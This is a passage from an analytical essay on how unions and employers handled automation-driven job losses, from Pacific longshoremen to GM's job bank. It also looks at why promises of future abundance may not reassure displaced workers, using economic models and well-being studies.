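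The $7,920 that longshoremen received after working until retirement equalled about 16 months of the guaranteed wage. Pennsylvania's displaced workers later lost about 18 months' pay over six years, but unlike the longshoremen, they had lost their jobs.

The employers limited what they could owe. The wage guarantee did not apply if a weak economy reduced the amount of cargo, and all benefits would shrink in proportion if the fund ran short. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day. An arbitrator settled disputes. The commitment was binding in nearly every respect, but the employers guaranteed a total sum more firmly than any individual worker's benefit.

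The agreement covered only "fully registered" men. In 1958 the union and the employers had created a second class of longshoremen, B-men, who took the jobs that fully registered men left. Lim reports that San Francisco hired 743 of them, about 60% of whom were young Black men. They had to be available for work on at least 70% of days, even when there was none. They did most of the heavy work in ships' holds, which became harder as the old rules disappeared. The coast's B-men, who then numbered about 2,000, could not vote on the agreement, which the union approved by 7,882 votes to 3,695.

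In 1963 the union and employers struck 82 San Francisco B-men off the register, which ended their jobs on the waterfront. A group of them fought the decision for 18 years. One of the 82, Stan Weir, argued in *B Men and Automation* (1967) that B-men and casual workers helped earn the fund's money by moving cargo but could not draw on it. Weir was an opponent of the union's president, Harry Bridges, but the text of the agreement confirms that the fund excluded both groups.

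The men the agreement did cover were lucky in their timing. Cargo rose from 18 million tons in 1961 to 31 million in 1966, so total hours of work increased even though output per hour rose by about 40%. The number of fully registered men fell from 12,700 in 1959 to about 10,600 in 1966 as men retired or died. The wage guarantee went unused, and in 1966 the two sides divided the money behind it, about $13 million, among the fully registered men at roughly $1,200 each. FoundSF estimates that the agreement saved employers about $200 million, nearly seven times what they paid.

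Containers arrived in large numbers only after that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) shows that the coast's workforce, including clerks and foremen, fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. In 1971 the longshoremen began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days, mainly over who should pack and unpack containers. The Bureau's *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* reports that the settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered workers and, for the first time, 18 hours to B-men. Employers' liability for these guarantees was limited to $5.2 million a year. Employers also agreed to pay about $800,000 to people who had not received their full death and disability benefits under the earlier fund.

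Longshore work remained a good job for those who kept it. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025), fully registered longshore workers with at least 2,000 paid hours earned an average of $225,848 in 2024. The association bargains against the union and has reason to publicise high pay, but it also claims that the pension plan is fully funded, for which the workers deserve as much credit as the association.

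### Coal miners and the payment per ton

The United Mine Workers also accepted machines, but its members' benefits came from a charge on every ton of coal. After the war, mine owners brought in more mechanical loaders and then the continuous miner, which cuts coal from the face and loads it in one operation. The union's president, John L. Lewis, did not resist. He preferred an industry with fewer, better-paid miners to one that kept everybody on low wages.

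Lewis had great bargaining power in 1946, when coal still heated homes and drove trains. A national strike led the government to seize the mines, and the interior secretary, Julius Krug, negotiated with him. They agreed on a welfare and retirement fund, paid for by five cents on each ton of coal, and a separate medical fund, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. The mine owners accepted a reorganised fund in their national agreement of 1950. By October 1952 they were paying 40 cents a ton, according to the magazine Facing South.

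The fund paid pensions of $100 a month, gave miners' families medical care, and eventually built ten hospitals. In *A Social Contract for the Coal Fields*, Mulcahy likens it to a private version of Social Security. Its medical care was a great improvement for miners in remote towns who had relied on a company doctor. But the fund was not designed to compensate miners who lost their jobs to machines, and it offered no severance pay, retraining or guarantee of work.

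Mine owners had a clear duty to pay into the fund. When one of them, F. Arnold Lowry, withheld his contributions, the trustees sued him. They lost at trial but won on appeal, in an opinion by Judge Albert V. Bryan.

Miners had much weaker rights to the money once it was in the fund. The 1946 agreement gave the trustees "full authority" over who was eligible and how much they received, as the Heritage Foundation's *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago No Justification for Pension* points out. The paper argues against a public rescue of miners' pensions, but it is right about the agreement's wording. By the early 1950s Lewis, who had negotiated the contributions, chaired the three trustees and so helped decide whose benefits to cut off.

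A fund financed by a charge per ton does not lose income when machines replace miners, as long as output holds steady. At 40 cents a ton, 1,000 tons bring in $400 whether 200 people or 50 dig the coal. But the fund's income falls when coal sales fall. Between 1950 and 1960, output of bituminous coal, the main type, fell by about a fifth as railways and households switched to oil and gas. Employment fell by about 60%, from roughly 416,000 to 169,000. Some small mine owners also stopped paying, while the fund still had to support older miners who had retired.

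The trustees responded by cutting benefits. In 1954 they ended cash aid for disabled miners and widows. In 1960 they withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, a cut that fell directly on displaced miners who had not found another job in mining. In 1961 they reduced the pension from $100 a month to $75. They also gave up the hospitals. Miners who stayed employed benefited most from the bargain.

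Mulcahy reports that the original fund's medical service ended in 1978. Under later agreements, separate trusts took over pensions and medical cover, and a fact sheet from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found both health trusts in deficit in the early 1990s. Company bankruptcies then weakened the newer pension fund. ISHN's *Retired miners risk losing health care, pensions* quotes the union's president, Cecil Roberts, as saying that courts were letting more and more firms stop contributing. At the time, the fund paid 89,000 retired miners and widows an average of $560 a month. Congress rescued the pension fund with public money in 2019. The union's own account, UMWA's *Pensions & Retiree Health Care*, says that the funds still support just under 100,000 people, so the promise partly survived, though public money now supports the benefits of many of them.

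### Retraining at Armour

Armour, one of the largest American meatpackers, was closing old plants as it modernised. In 1959 it shut six and laid off about 5,000 people. Its two main unions could strike at the remaining plants, but they could not make the company keep an obsolete slaughterhouse open, and newer rivals elsewhere had lower costs. The unions therefore had little to bargain with. Longshoremen could offer to give up rules that cost employers money every day, but Armour did not need its workers' permission to close a plant.

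The unions won a fund of up to $500,000, to which Armour contributed one cent for every hundred pounds of meat it shipped. That came to about $100 for each person laid off in 1959, but no worker had a right to a particular sum. The Automation Fund Committee, made up of company and union members and neutral outsiders, including the economist George Shultz, decided how to use the money. Its purpose was to study displacement and try out remedies such as retraining and transfers between plants. The union contract separately provided severance pay that rose with length of service.

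The committee got its first real test in 1960, when Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant. By the usual figures, more than 400 people lost their jobs and about 170 of them applied for retraining. After testing the applicants, the committee's advisers thought about 60 could benefit from a course. They told the others that their best chance was casual manual labour. Few of those who took a course found work that used it.

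At most one in seven of the displaced workers was likely to be retrained. Many were middle-aged and had little schooling, and their meat-cutting skills were of no use in an office or a garage. Some had to look for work immediately and could not spend months in a classroom. The committee commissioned Wilcock and Franke's *Oklahoma City survey of former Armour workers, 1960-1961* (1961) to find out what had happened to the workers' employment and finances. By paying for that research, Armour and its unions at least made it harder for other companies to claim that a retraining course would solve the problem.

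The results probably helped the unions in the next bargaining round. Their 1961 contract required 90 days' notice of a closure, gave workers a right to transfer to other plants, and provided $65 a week to those waiting for a place. These terms were worth more than the courses because they gave individuals something definite. But a transfer could mean moving hundreds of miles, often to another plant with an uncertain future. The committee continued to help at plant closures for several years, according to the archive catalogue SNAC.

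### Printers in New York and London

In the 1960s, newspaper printers set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal. Computers and photographic typesetting could do the same job with far fewer people. For about a decade, the New York printers' union, Typographical Union No. 6, was strong enough to keep the new equipment out. Time's *Unions* reports that when the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of any savings on wages, and the paper gave up the machine. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* says that in 1965 the city's publishers bargained away their right to introduce new automation.

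By 1974 the union was losing this power. When it struck the Daily News that May, the paper showed it could print two million copies a day without its printers. The union's president, Bertram Powers, still had a contract that restricted automation, and newspapers could not recover advertising lost during a strike. Before the restriction lost its bargaining value, he exchanged it for job security.

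A July 1974 deal let The New York Times and the Daily News automate typesetting completely. *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* records that the papers guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes in return, 810 of them at the Times. The guarantee was for life, although the contract ran for eleven years. Union members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press*.

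The two papers paid the guaranteed printers' wages rather than setting aside a lump sum, and their costs fell each time a printer left. The Times printed its last Linotype issue in July 1978, and its printers learned to paste up pages from photographic type. The guarantee did not cover people who might have become printers later. Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, concludes that New York's unions had some success in protecting their members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar work for future generations. In 1978 the papers' pressmen reached a similar settlement after a strike. The settlement guaranteed the jobs of regular pressmen and let the publishers shrink the workforce, according to the Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978).

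After the Daily News went bankrupt, its prospective buyer refused to take on the typesetters' guarantees. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the paper to cancel the contract that contained them.

London's newspaper printers bargained too late. Rupert Murdoch's News International printed The Times, the Sun and two Sunday papers on machinery that in some cases dated from 1913. While negotiating with the print unions, it secretly equipped a modern plant two miles away at Wapping. It also recruited other staff to run the plant and arranged its own delivery lorries. When the unions called a strike on 24 January 1986, the company could already publish without them.

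News International dismissed the strikers the same day. *The Wapping Dispute*, by the British trade union federation TUC, says that 5,500 people lost their jobs, including clerks, copytakers and some journalists, and that 670 printers at Wapping replaced 6,800. Other accounts give 6,000 dismissals. MayDay Rooms' *The Sack* notes that they received no redundancy pay, which British employers normally owe when they abolish jobs. The company had taken legal advice that people dismissed during a strike could not claim it. The encyclopedia article *Wapping dispute* gives an estimated saving of £40 million, or about £7,000 per person.

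The unions picketed for more than a year. Courts seized the unions' assets because the unions had broken new laws against industrial action at other companies, and the police kept the plant open. A speaker at a seminar reported by History & Policy (2011) said that union leaders sought a settlement throughout, while Murdoch was in no hurry. When the dispute ended, former staff received payments but did not get their jobs back.

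The machines were similar in the two cities, so technology cannot explain why the New York printers got jobs for life while News International's were dismissed. The New York publishers needed the union's agreement before they could automate, whereas News International had a finished plant, a replacement workforce and a more favourable law. Its case also shows that striking is risky once an employer can operate without the strikers.

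### General Motors and the job bank

In 1984 American car makers were buying many robots, and the UAW feared mass layoffs. General Motors had returned to high profits and wanted to automate without constant disputes, while the union could still shut GM's plants. The two sides agreed on a job bank, which kept workers on the payroll if they lost their work to robots or other changes. GM initially capped its commitment at $1 billion over six years. The job bank began as a way to persuade the union to accept robots, according to The Vindicator's *After two decades, jobs bank on notice*. Ford and Chrysler also set up job banks.

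Milne-Tyte (2009) reports in *GM ends its jobs bank program* that the bank accepted workers whose jobs disappeared for any reason except falling car sales. By the 2000s, most entrants had already been out of work for about 11 months. The bank did not cover short shutdowns, new hires with little seniority or employees of outside suppliers. According to Assembly's *Breaking the Bank*, members could study, do community service or, in some cases, just sit in the plant while GM looked for another job for them.

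Milne-Tyte puts their pay at about 90% of salary, and Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors* (2009) puts it at nearly 100%. Either was generous by the standards of this history. A mid-2000s estimate in the Sun Journal put the average cost, including benefits, at about $130,000 per person a year. The bank then had about 10,000 members at the three car makers and the parts maker Delphi, which implies a total of about $1.3 billion a year. GM had about 3,500 of those members, so its share would have been about $455 million.

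Most of these people had not lost their jobs to robots. GM was closing factories as foreign competitors took its customers, and it expected two more plants to add at least 2,000 people to the bank in a single year. The founders had assumed that GM would keep growing and soon find work for anyone displaced by a robot. Gary Chaison, a professor of industrial relations, told The Vindicator that he didn't think the founders ever expected to have to worry about the cost.

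Klier and Rubenstein (2012) describe how car sales collapsed in 2008 after nearly a decade at record levels of 16 to 17 million a year. GM and Chrysler needed $17.4 billion in government loans, and the government made ending the job banks a condition. By then, after large buyouts, GM's job bank had shrunk to 1,600 people. At $130,000 each, they cost about $208 million a year, less than 1% of the $30.9 billion GM lost in 2008. The job bank did not ruin GM, but it had become very hard to justify to taxpayers why the company was paying people who weren't building cars.

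The job bank closed on 2 February 2009. According to the television station 6abc, its members moved to a mixture of state unemployment benefit and company payments worth about 72% of their wages. These usually lasted around 48 weeks. The job bank had lasted 25 years, so many of the workers it was meant to reassure in 1984 had reached retirement with their income intact. The people laid off from Factory Zero have no equivalent, though the original rule might have excluded them anyway because GM blames weak sales for those cuts.

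### What made a promise hold

| Episode | Money behind the promise | What workers or their union could enforce | Who was on the list | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific longshoremen, 1960 | $29 million in a joint fund | Payments and benefits, through an arbitrator | Fully registered men only | Paid almost in full; renewed in 1966 |
| Coal miners, 1950 | A charge on each ton, up to 40 cents | Owners' contributions, but no fixed benefit | Whoever the trustees chose | Cuts from 1954; later public rescue |
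| Armour, 1959 | Up to $500,000 | Company contributions, but no individual payment | Nobody by name | Little useful retraining; better contract in 1961 |
| New York printers, 1974 | The newspapers' payrolls | Employment for life | 1,785 people | Cancelled at the Daily News after bankruptcy |
| London printers, 1986 | None | Redundancy pay, until they went on strike | Nobody | Dismissal, then a settlement after a year |
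| General Motors, 1984 | GM's payroll, with a spending limit | Pay under the union contract | A group that grew with each closure | Ended in 2009 as a condition of government loans |

Money set aside in advance helped most when specific people were entitled to it. Armour also paid into a fund, but a meatpacker who failed the aptitude test had no claim on it. The miners' fund collected far more money, but its trustees could still take away a widow's cheque. The longshoremen had a fund and a published table of benefits listing ages, years of service and dollar amounts, so a man of 60 could work out what he would receive.

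Enforcement mattered for the same reason. A union with a right to arbitration could settle a dispute over a longshoreman's benefit without striking again, although the unpaid $800,000 shows that this did not always work. In coal, courts could readily enforce only the owners' promise to the fund. The London printers had a legal right to compensation, but they lost it when they went on strike, which was their other source of power.

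A closed list of protected workers kept the employer's cost predictable. Once the New York papers had named 1,785 printers, nobody could be added, so every retirement reduced the cost. GM's list stayed open to workers from any plant it closed, so the cost rose just as the company's position worsened. That difference is probably why Powers could get a lifetime guarantee, while the UAW's guarantee depended on each new contract. Workers left off a closed list lose out. B-men did the hardest work under the longshore agreement without a vote or a benefit, and the next generation of printers never got jobs. Existing members approve these contracts, so they tend to protect themselves first.

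None of this helps much if the employer fails. The Daily News printers had a closed list and an enforceable contract and still lost their guarantee in bankruptcy. Pacific longshoremen were safer because an association of employers owed them the money, so the fund could survive the failure of one shipping line. Their agreement was well designed, but they were also lucky that cargo never slumped. If it had fallen by a third in the early 1960s, as coal sales did in some regions, the wage guarantee would not have applied and the fund might have run short.

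Employers could in principle protect workers' compensation from a company bankruptcy by putting the money in a trust at the start. This is much easier for a bonus than for a job guarantee. At $130,000 per person a year, GM's original $1 billion would have supported the bank's 3,500 members of the mid-2000s for just over two years. A company that promises displaced workers a wage for life usually does not have the money yet, so its workers have to judge whether it will still be earning enough in 20 years.

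## Why might a promise of future abundance fail to reassure?

Under the promise of abundance, no particular person or company owes a displaced worker anything, whereas the Pacific longshoremen and the New York printers knew exactly which employers owed them money. Some workers also doubt that robots will ever make everyone rich, but even a worker who fully believed they will could have good reasons to oppose the robots in their own plant.

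One reason is that a single plant's decision to automate has almost no effect on when the promised abundance arrives. Suppose robots do make everyone rich by 2045. The workers at one car plant will share in that wealth whether their employer automates in 2027 or 2037, but in the second case they will also have had ten more years of wages. If workers everywhere held out, the abundance would arrive later, which would harm the poor and the sick, who might gain most from it. That is a good argument for society to pay workers to accept automation, but it gives no individual worker a reason to accept it without compensation.

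### Gains that could compensate the losers

Economists often judge a change by the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that the payment need only be possible in theory. If the winners actually paid, leaving some people better off and nobody worse off, the change would be a Pareto improvement, and everyone would support it. Economists therefore also call the test the "potential Pareto improvement test".

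Suppose new robots save a factory $10 million a year, and its 100 displaced workers lose $20,000 a year each, or $2 million in total. The gains outweigh the losses, since the owner could pay the workers the full $2 million and still keep $8 million. That remains true if the owner keeps all $10 million. A worker who hears that the gains outweigh the losses therefore learns that the company could afford to compensate them, but not whether it will. The Leeds merchants' claim that machines increased trade could have been true even if the hand scribblers received none of the gain. Pacific employers did share their savings, but they faced a union that could close every port.

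The test lets economists ask whether a change increases total wealth without first deciding who deserves what, which many of them regard as a question for voters. Hicks did not recommend always compensating losers, but according to Feldman he urged economists to be more explicit about which compensation policies would be appropriate, a step that is easy to skip. DeMartino's *Harming Irreparably* criticises the test as a main defence of financial liberalisation and related reforms, which leading economists promoted even though they knew that many people would suffer. The harm often fell on the most vulnerable, and DeMartino argues that some of it was avoidable.

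The test also counts every dollar equally, even though a laid-off assembler could lose a house without $20,000 that a large shareholder may hardly notice.

Defenders of the test can reply that people should judge it by the combined result of many changes. Someone who loses from one new machine gains from hundreds of others, as a buyer of cheaper goods or as a worker in a new industry. The historical record supports this argument. About 40% of American workers worked on farms in 1900. Fewer than 2% do now, and income per person is roughly seven times as high. Machines displaced many farmhands, and nearly all of their great-grandchildren live better as a result.

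This reply is strong for families over several generations, and for young people with decades left to benefit from other changes. It is much weaker for a 55-year-old in a one-factory town, who loses a lot and has little time to make it up. Likewise, the promise of abundance has good precedents as a forecast about people in general, but the workers who hear it want to know what will happen to them.

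### How the United States divides its income

Most households can benefit from automation only through wages, stock they own, or the government. Wages have recently made up a smaller part of gross domestic income, which is everything people and companies earn from production in the country, including profits and rents. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which relies on Commerce Department data.

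Employee pay's annual share of gross domestic income peaked at 58.4% in 1970, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). The bureau's 2026 update puts the share at 50.9% for 2025. International Business Times reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, though the official table shows that 1929 itself was also below half, at 49.5%. Comparing the two years makes 2026 look better for workers than it should, because many more Americans ran their own farms and shops in 1929, and their earnings do not count as employee pay.

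A separate official measure has also hit a low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The two percentages differ because they cover different parts of the economy.

Employees' income can rise even as their share of total income falls. If total income grows from 100 to 110 while the employees' share slips from 51% to 49.6%, their income rises by 7%, from 51 to about 54.6, while everyone else's combined income rises by 13%. The American economy has been growing in roughly this uneven way. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% and that profits rose by $206 billion in the quarter.

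The American economy produces about $33 trillion a year, so the gap between 58.4% and 49.6% is worth about $2.9 trillion annually. Automation is only one possible reason for it, alongside weaker unions, foreign competition and the growing dominance of a few very profitable companies, so these figures can't prove that automation caused the gap. But they are evidence that an economy can grow for decades while employees' share of it shrinks.

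Workers could make up for lost wages if they owned shares in the companies that automate, but few own much. Beraja and Zorzi note in *Inefficient Automation* (2024) that the wealthiest 10% of American households hold almost all company shares. An assembler with a small pension fund gains something when car makers' profits rise, though rarely enough to replace a wage.

In *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, Alexander (2026) argues that the greatest danger, an economy that no longer needs to pay its people, would not appear in any one company's accounts. Each firm that saves on wages looks healthier, and the loss of wages is visible only across all firms combined. The United States is a long way from that point, since employees still receive about half of all income. But the argument explains why a company can truthfully report that its own automation went well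 without addressing the larger worry.

### Sixty people gain, and sixty vote against

Workers may also reject a plan that would benefit most of them, because they don't know which of them it would benefit. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how this can happen with trade reform, and pointed out that their logic applies to any change whose winners and losers are partly unknown in advance.

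Imagine a plant where 40 technicians and 60 assemblers, all on the same pay, vote on whether to install robots. The robots would raise the technicians' pay by 20%. The company would also retrain 20 assemblers as technicians and raise their pay by 20%, but the other 40 assemblers would take a 20% pay cut. Everyone knows these numbers, but nobody knows which assemblers will be retrained.

An assembler has one chance in three of gaining 20% and two chances in three of losing 20%:

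(1/3 × 20%) − (2/3 × 20%) = −6.7%

| Group | People | What would actually happen | What each person expects | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 40 | Gain 20% | Gain 20% | For |
| Assemblers who would get a place | 20 | Gain 20% | Lose 6.7% | Against |
| Assemblers who would not | 40 | Lose 20% | Lose 6.7% | Against |

The plan would raise total pay by 4% and leave 60 people better off, yet it fails by 60 votes to 40. The assemblers have made no mistake. Aversion to risk doesn't explain their votes either, because the calculation assumes that they care only about the average result.

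Managers sometimes tell reluctant workers that they will be glad of the change afterwards. In this example only 20 of the 60 assemblers would be, but their support would turn the minority in favour of the robots into a majority. Fernandez and Rodrik describe the same pattern in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments imposed trade reform despite little enthusiasm from businesses, which then became its firmest defenders. Opposition beforehand is therefore poor evidence that a plan is bad. However, the firms that the reforms ruined were no longer there to oppose them.

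Later approval can mislead in another way. Ciccone's comment on *Resistance to Reform* (2004) points out that a reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it, and that they will then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it had they fully known the outcome. For example, an assembler who has spent two years learning to maintain robots will not want the company to remove them.

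Uncertainty can also lead workers to accept a plan that harms most of them. Another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, adapted to a factory, has 10 technicians and 90 assemblers. Twenty of the assemblers would gain 30%, and the other 70 would lose 6.7%. Without knowing which group they will be in, the assemblers each expect to gain about 1.5%, so they all vote in favour, and 70 then regret it. Voters in a country can repeal a reform they regret, but if they reject one, they never find out whether they would have gained from it. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this difference biases politics towards the status quo. Factory workers seldom get a second vote, and they cannot bring back the old line once the company has scrapped it, so they have more reason than voters to be careful the first time.

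The result depends heavily on how many people the company retrains. When possible gains and losses are equal, assemblers should favour the robots if more than half of them will be retrained. At Armour's Oklahoma City plant, at most one displaced worker in seven was likely to be retrained. At those odds, each assembler in the example would expect to lose 14.3%. Workers often don't know the odds. Toyota, for example, has not disclosed which jobs it will leave to people. A lights-out factory is also about as large a change as a workforce can face, and Fernandez and Rodrik note that when people dislike risk, as most do, a larger reform can strengthen their preference for the status quo.

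A company could win the vote in the first example by naming the 20 assemblers in advance. They would switch sides, and the plan would pass by 60 votes to 40. This would not help the other 40 assemblers, who would only become more certain of their loss. To help them, the winners would have to share their gains. If everyone earned $50,000, the 60 winners would gain $600,000 a year between them, the 40 losers would lose $400,000, and full compensation would still leave the winners with $200,000. But Fernandez and Rodrik warn that once the change is made, the new majority has an incentive to break any agreement to compensate the losers.

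### Ten years of losses before the first payment

Displaced workers lose wages immediately, while the abundance is supposed to come later. Suppose a worker who earned $60,000 loses $15,000 a year for 15 years, a 25% loss like the one researchers measured in Pennsylvania, and is promised $20,000 a year from year 11 to year 30. The promised $400,000 is more than the total loss of $225,000, but the worker would lose $150,000 before the payments began.

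Money that arrives later is worth less, because money in hand can earn interest or pay off a debt. At 3% interest, $100 in ten years' time is worth about $74 today. The same adjustment for every payment gives:

- value of the loss today: 15,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $179,000
- value of the promise today: 20,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.03 ÷ 1.03¹⁰ ≈ $221,000

The promise is worth accepting only if its chance of being kept is at least about 81% ($179,000 divided by $221,000). Few people would give any thirty-year economic forecast odds that high.

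The interest rate matters a great deal, and someone without a job rarely gets a good one.

| Interest rate | Value of the loss today | Value of the promise today | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $225,000 | $400,000 | 56% |
| 3% | $179,000 | $221,000 | 81% |
| 5% | $156,000 | $153,000 | Not even certainty is enough |
| 8% | $128,000 | $91,000 | Not even certainty is enough |

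A family can't pay this month's mortgage with a chance of being rich in ten years, even if that chance is worth as much on paper as the income they lose. Believers in abundance can fairly object that $20,000 a year is far too modest. If robots make society very rich, the payment might be $100,000 a year, and at 3% interest a 16% chance of that would be enough to break even, so even a sceptic might accept Musk's "universal high income" as a fair exchange. But this calculation ignores that the first few thousand dollars a family loses will hurt far more than the last few thousand of a large future income would please them. The worker's age also matters, because even if the original $20,000 arrives every year as promised, someone displaced at 45 will be 71 before the payments make up for the loss at 3% interest.

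Beraja and Zorzi built an economic model of this gap between early losses and later recovery. In the model, automation lowers pay in some occupations, and workers in those occupations only occasionally get a chance to move to others. Some who move are unemployed or retraining for a time first, and all lose some productivity because some of their skills don't carry over to the new job. Their income drops and then partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but lenders limit how much they can borrow, so they have to cut their spending when they are poorest.

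Companies deciding whether to automate compare future profits with present costs at the market interest rate. A worker who can no longer borrow values a dollar this year much more highly than that rate implies, and the companies don't take this into account. As a result, they automate faster than would be efficient, even by a standard that gives no weight to equality.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to American data and estimated that automation would reach its halfway point in 16 years if left alone. The best policy in the model delays that to 22 years. It taxes investment in automation at roughly 5% at first, rising to 7% over a decade and falling to about zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other existing workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. These effects are modest and come from a model, not from a country that tried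 the tax. They still count against the common assumption that slowing automation always makes society poorer. They don't support stopping automation, because the tax eventually disappears.

The government could instead pay displaced workers directly. It would have to give each of them about $20,000 on average, in today's value, to help them as much as the tax does. The total would be far more than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

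Public borrowing could also solve the problem of timing. A government can usually borrow far more cheaply than an unemployed assembler, so it could pay the $15,000 a year from the start and recover the money from later growth. Beraja and Zorzi accept that no tax on automation would be needed if the government could fully make up for displaced workers' lack of credit, but they think this is unlikely in practice. People who are confident that abundance is coming should find such a loan attractive, since they expect the country to be able to repay it easily. If they recommend waiting but would not lend against the promise, they are asking displaced workers to take a risk they would not take themselves.

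### Who can collect after the robots arrive?

Workers also have to consider whether anyone will pay them when the money is due. Suppose a strike would cost a company $50 million while people run its plant, but only $2 million once robots do. The workers agree to the robots in return for $10 million, payable in five years. The company would much rather pay $10 million than face a strike when the deal is signed, but by the time the payment is due, a strike would cost it less than paying.

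The workers can foresee this, so they have reason to distrust the promise from the start. Even a company that fully intends to pay may be unable to convince anyone, because a dishonest company would use the same words. Economists call this a commitment problem.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared revolution. The elites could have promised to share their wealth instead, but they would have had no reason to keep that promise once the danger passed. The vote would still give people power after that. Other scholars give more credit to competition between political parties. Whichever explanation is right, the argument suggests that people who are about to lose bargaining power should ask for something that will still protect them afterwards.

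The printers dismissed at Wapping found that a strike gives workers little leverage once their employer no longer needs them. Still, companies keep many promises that they could profitably break. A car maker with a dozen plants has to consider how workers at the other eleven will react if it breaks a promise at one, and General Motors paid for its job bank for 25 years. Reputation restrains a company less when it is automating its last plant or expects to hire few people again. Contracts and money paid into a trust in advance work better because they don't depend on the company's future interests.

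An income for everyone would have to come from a government, however, and one legislature generally cannot stop the next from changing the law. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, one of the closest existing things to a share of abundance. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money during a budget crisis, cutting the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year, so the amount residents received still depended on each year's budget, even though they had an entitlement under state law.

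Alaska's dividend survived, which also gives some reason for hope. American Social Security has paid monthly pensions since 1940, under governments of both parties. Displaced workers keep their votes, which puts them in a much better position than a nineteenth-century crowd. But votes help most when a large part of the population shares an interest. A party that refused to share the gains would probably lose if automation displaced most workers, but if it displaced 5% of them, in a few industrial towns, the other 95% could easily forget about them. The first factory workers to lose their jobs to robots will be in such a minority, however many people eventually join them.

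### What a job provides besides pay

Even a perfectly reliable income would replace only the wage. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, leaving most families without work. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman from the study who said that going back to the factory would be the happiest day of her life. She explained that this was "not only for the money", because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

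Jahoda later argued that employment gives people five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with others outside the family, a part in shared goals, status and identity, and regular activity. Few people take a job for these benefits, so workers may notice them only after losing the job.

Marienthal's families were also desperately poor, and poverty alone could have caused much of their misery. To separate the effect of work from the effect of money, Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law barred them from formal jobs. They randomly divided them into three groups. One group got a part-time job for two months, walking around their part of the camp four times a day and recording what their neighbours were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average. A second group received as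 much money without the work, and a third received only a small fee for answering weekly surveys.

The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar feelings into one index. Compared with the third group, those with a job scored 0.21 units higher. Those who received the same amount of money without a job scored only 0.06 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Employed people were also less likely to feel physically ill and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. When the work ended, about two-thirds of them were willing to work another week without pay.

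The reason the work helped is less clear. The refugees with jobs felt more valuable to their families, but Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that social contact or a sense of serving the community explained the benefit. The job didn't change how people spent the rest of their day. These results support Jahoda's general claim more than her particular list.

An assembler in Ohio is in a very different position from a refugee who has fled a massacre and is not legally allowed to work. The job was also light, public and part-time, with a considerate employer, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other kinds of work. But only 11% of the refugees had worked in the previous month, so hardly anyone could have felt ashamed of being the only person without a job, and work still improved their well-being. That counts against the idea that people would stop missing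 work once nobody else had any.

In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German survey data to follow long-term unemployed people as they reached retirement. These people became markedly more satisfied with life, even though little about their days had changed except that nobody expected them to have a job any more. If society came to regard people without work as it regards pensioners, a future in which work is optional might be much less painful than unemployment is now. But such attitudes usually change slowly, and a 40-year-old worker whose plant closes next spring will still be expected to have a job.

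Some factory jobs deserve to disappear. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, began work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961, where, as Alexander recounts, it pulled blistering die-cast parts from a press. Few people would argue that a person should have kept that task for the sake of self-worth. In *Industrial robots, Workers' safety, and Health* (2022), Rania Gihleb, Osea Giuntella, Luca Stella and Tianyi Wang found that parts of the United States where robots spread faster had fewer workplace injuries, about 1.2 fewer a year per 100 workers for a typical difference in exposure to robots. But those places also had more mental health problems and more deaths from drugs and alcohol. In Germany, robots made work physically lighter and reduced disability, with no clear effect on mental health.

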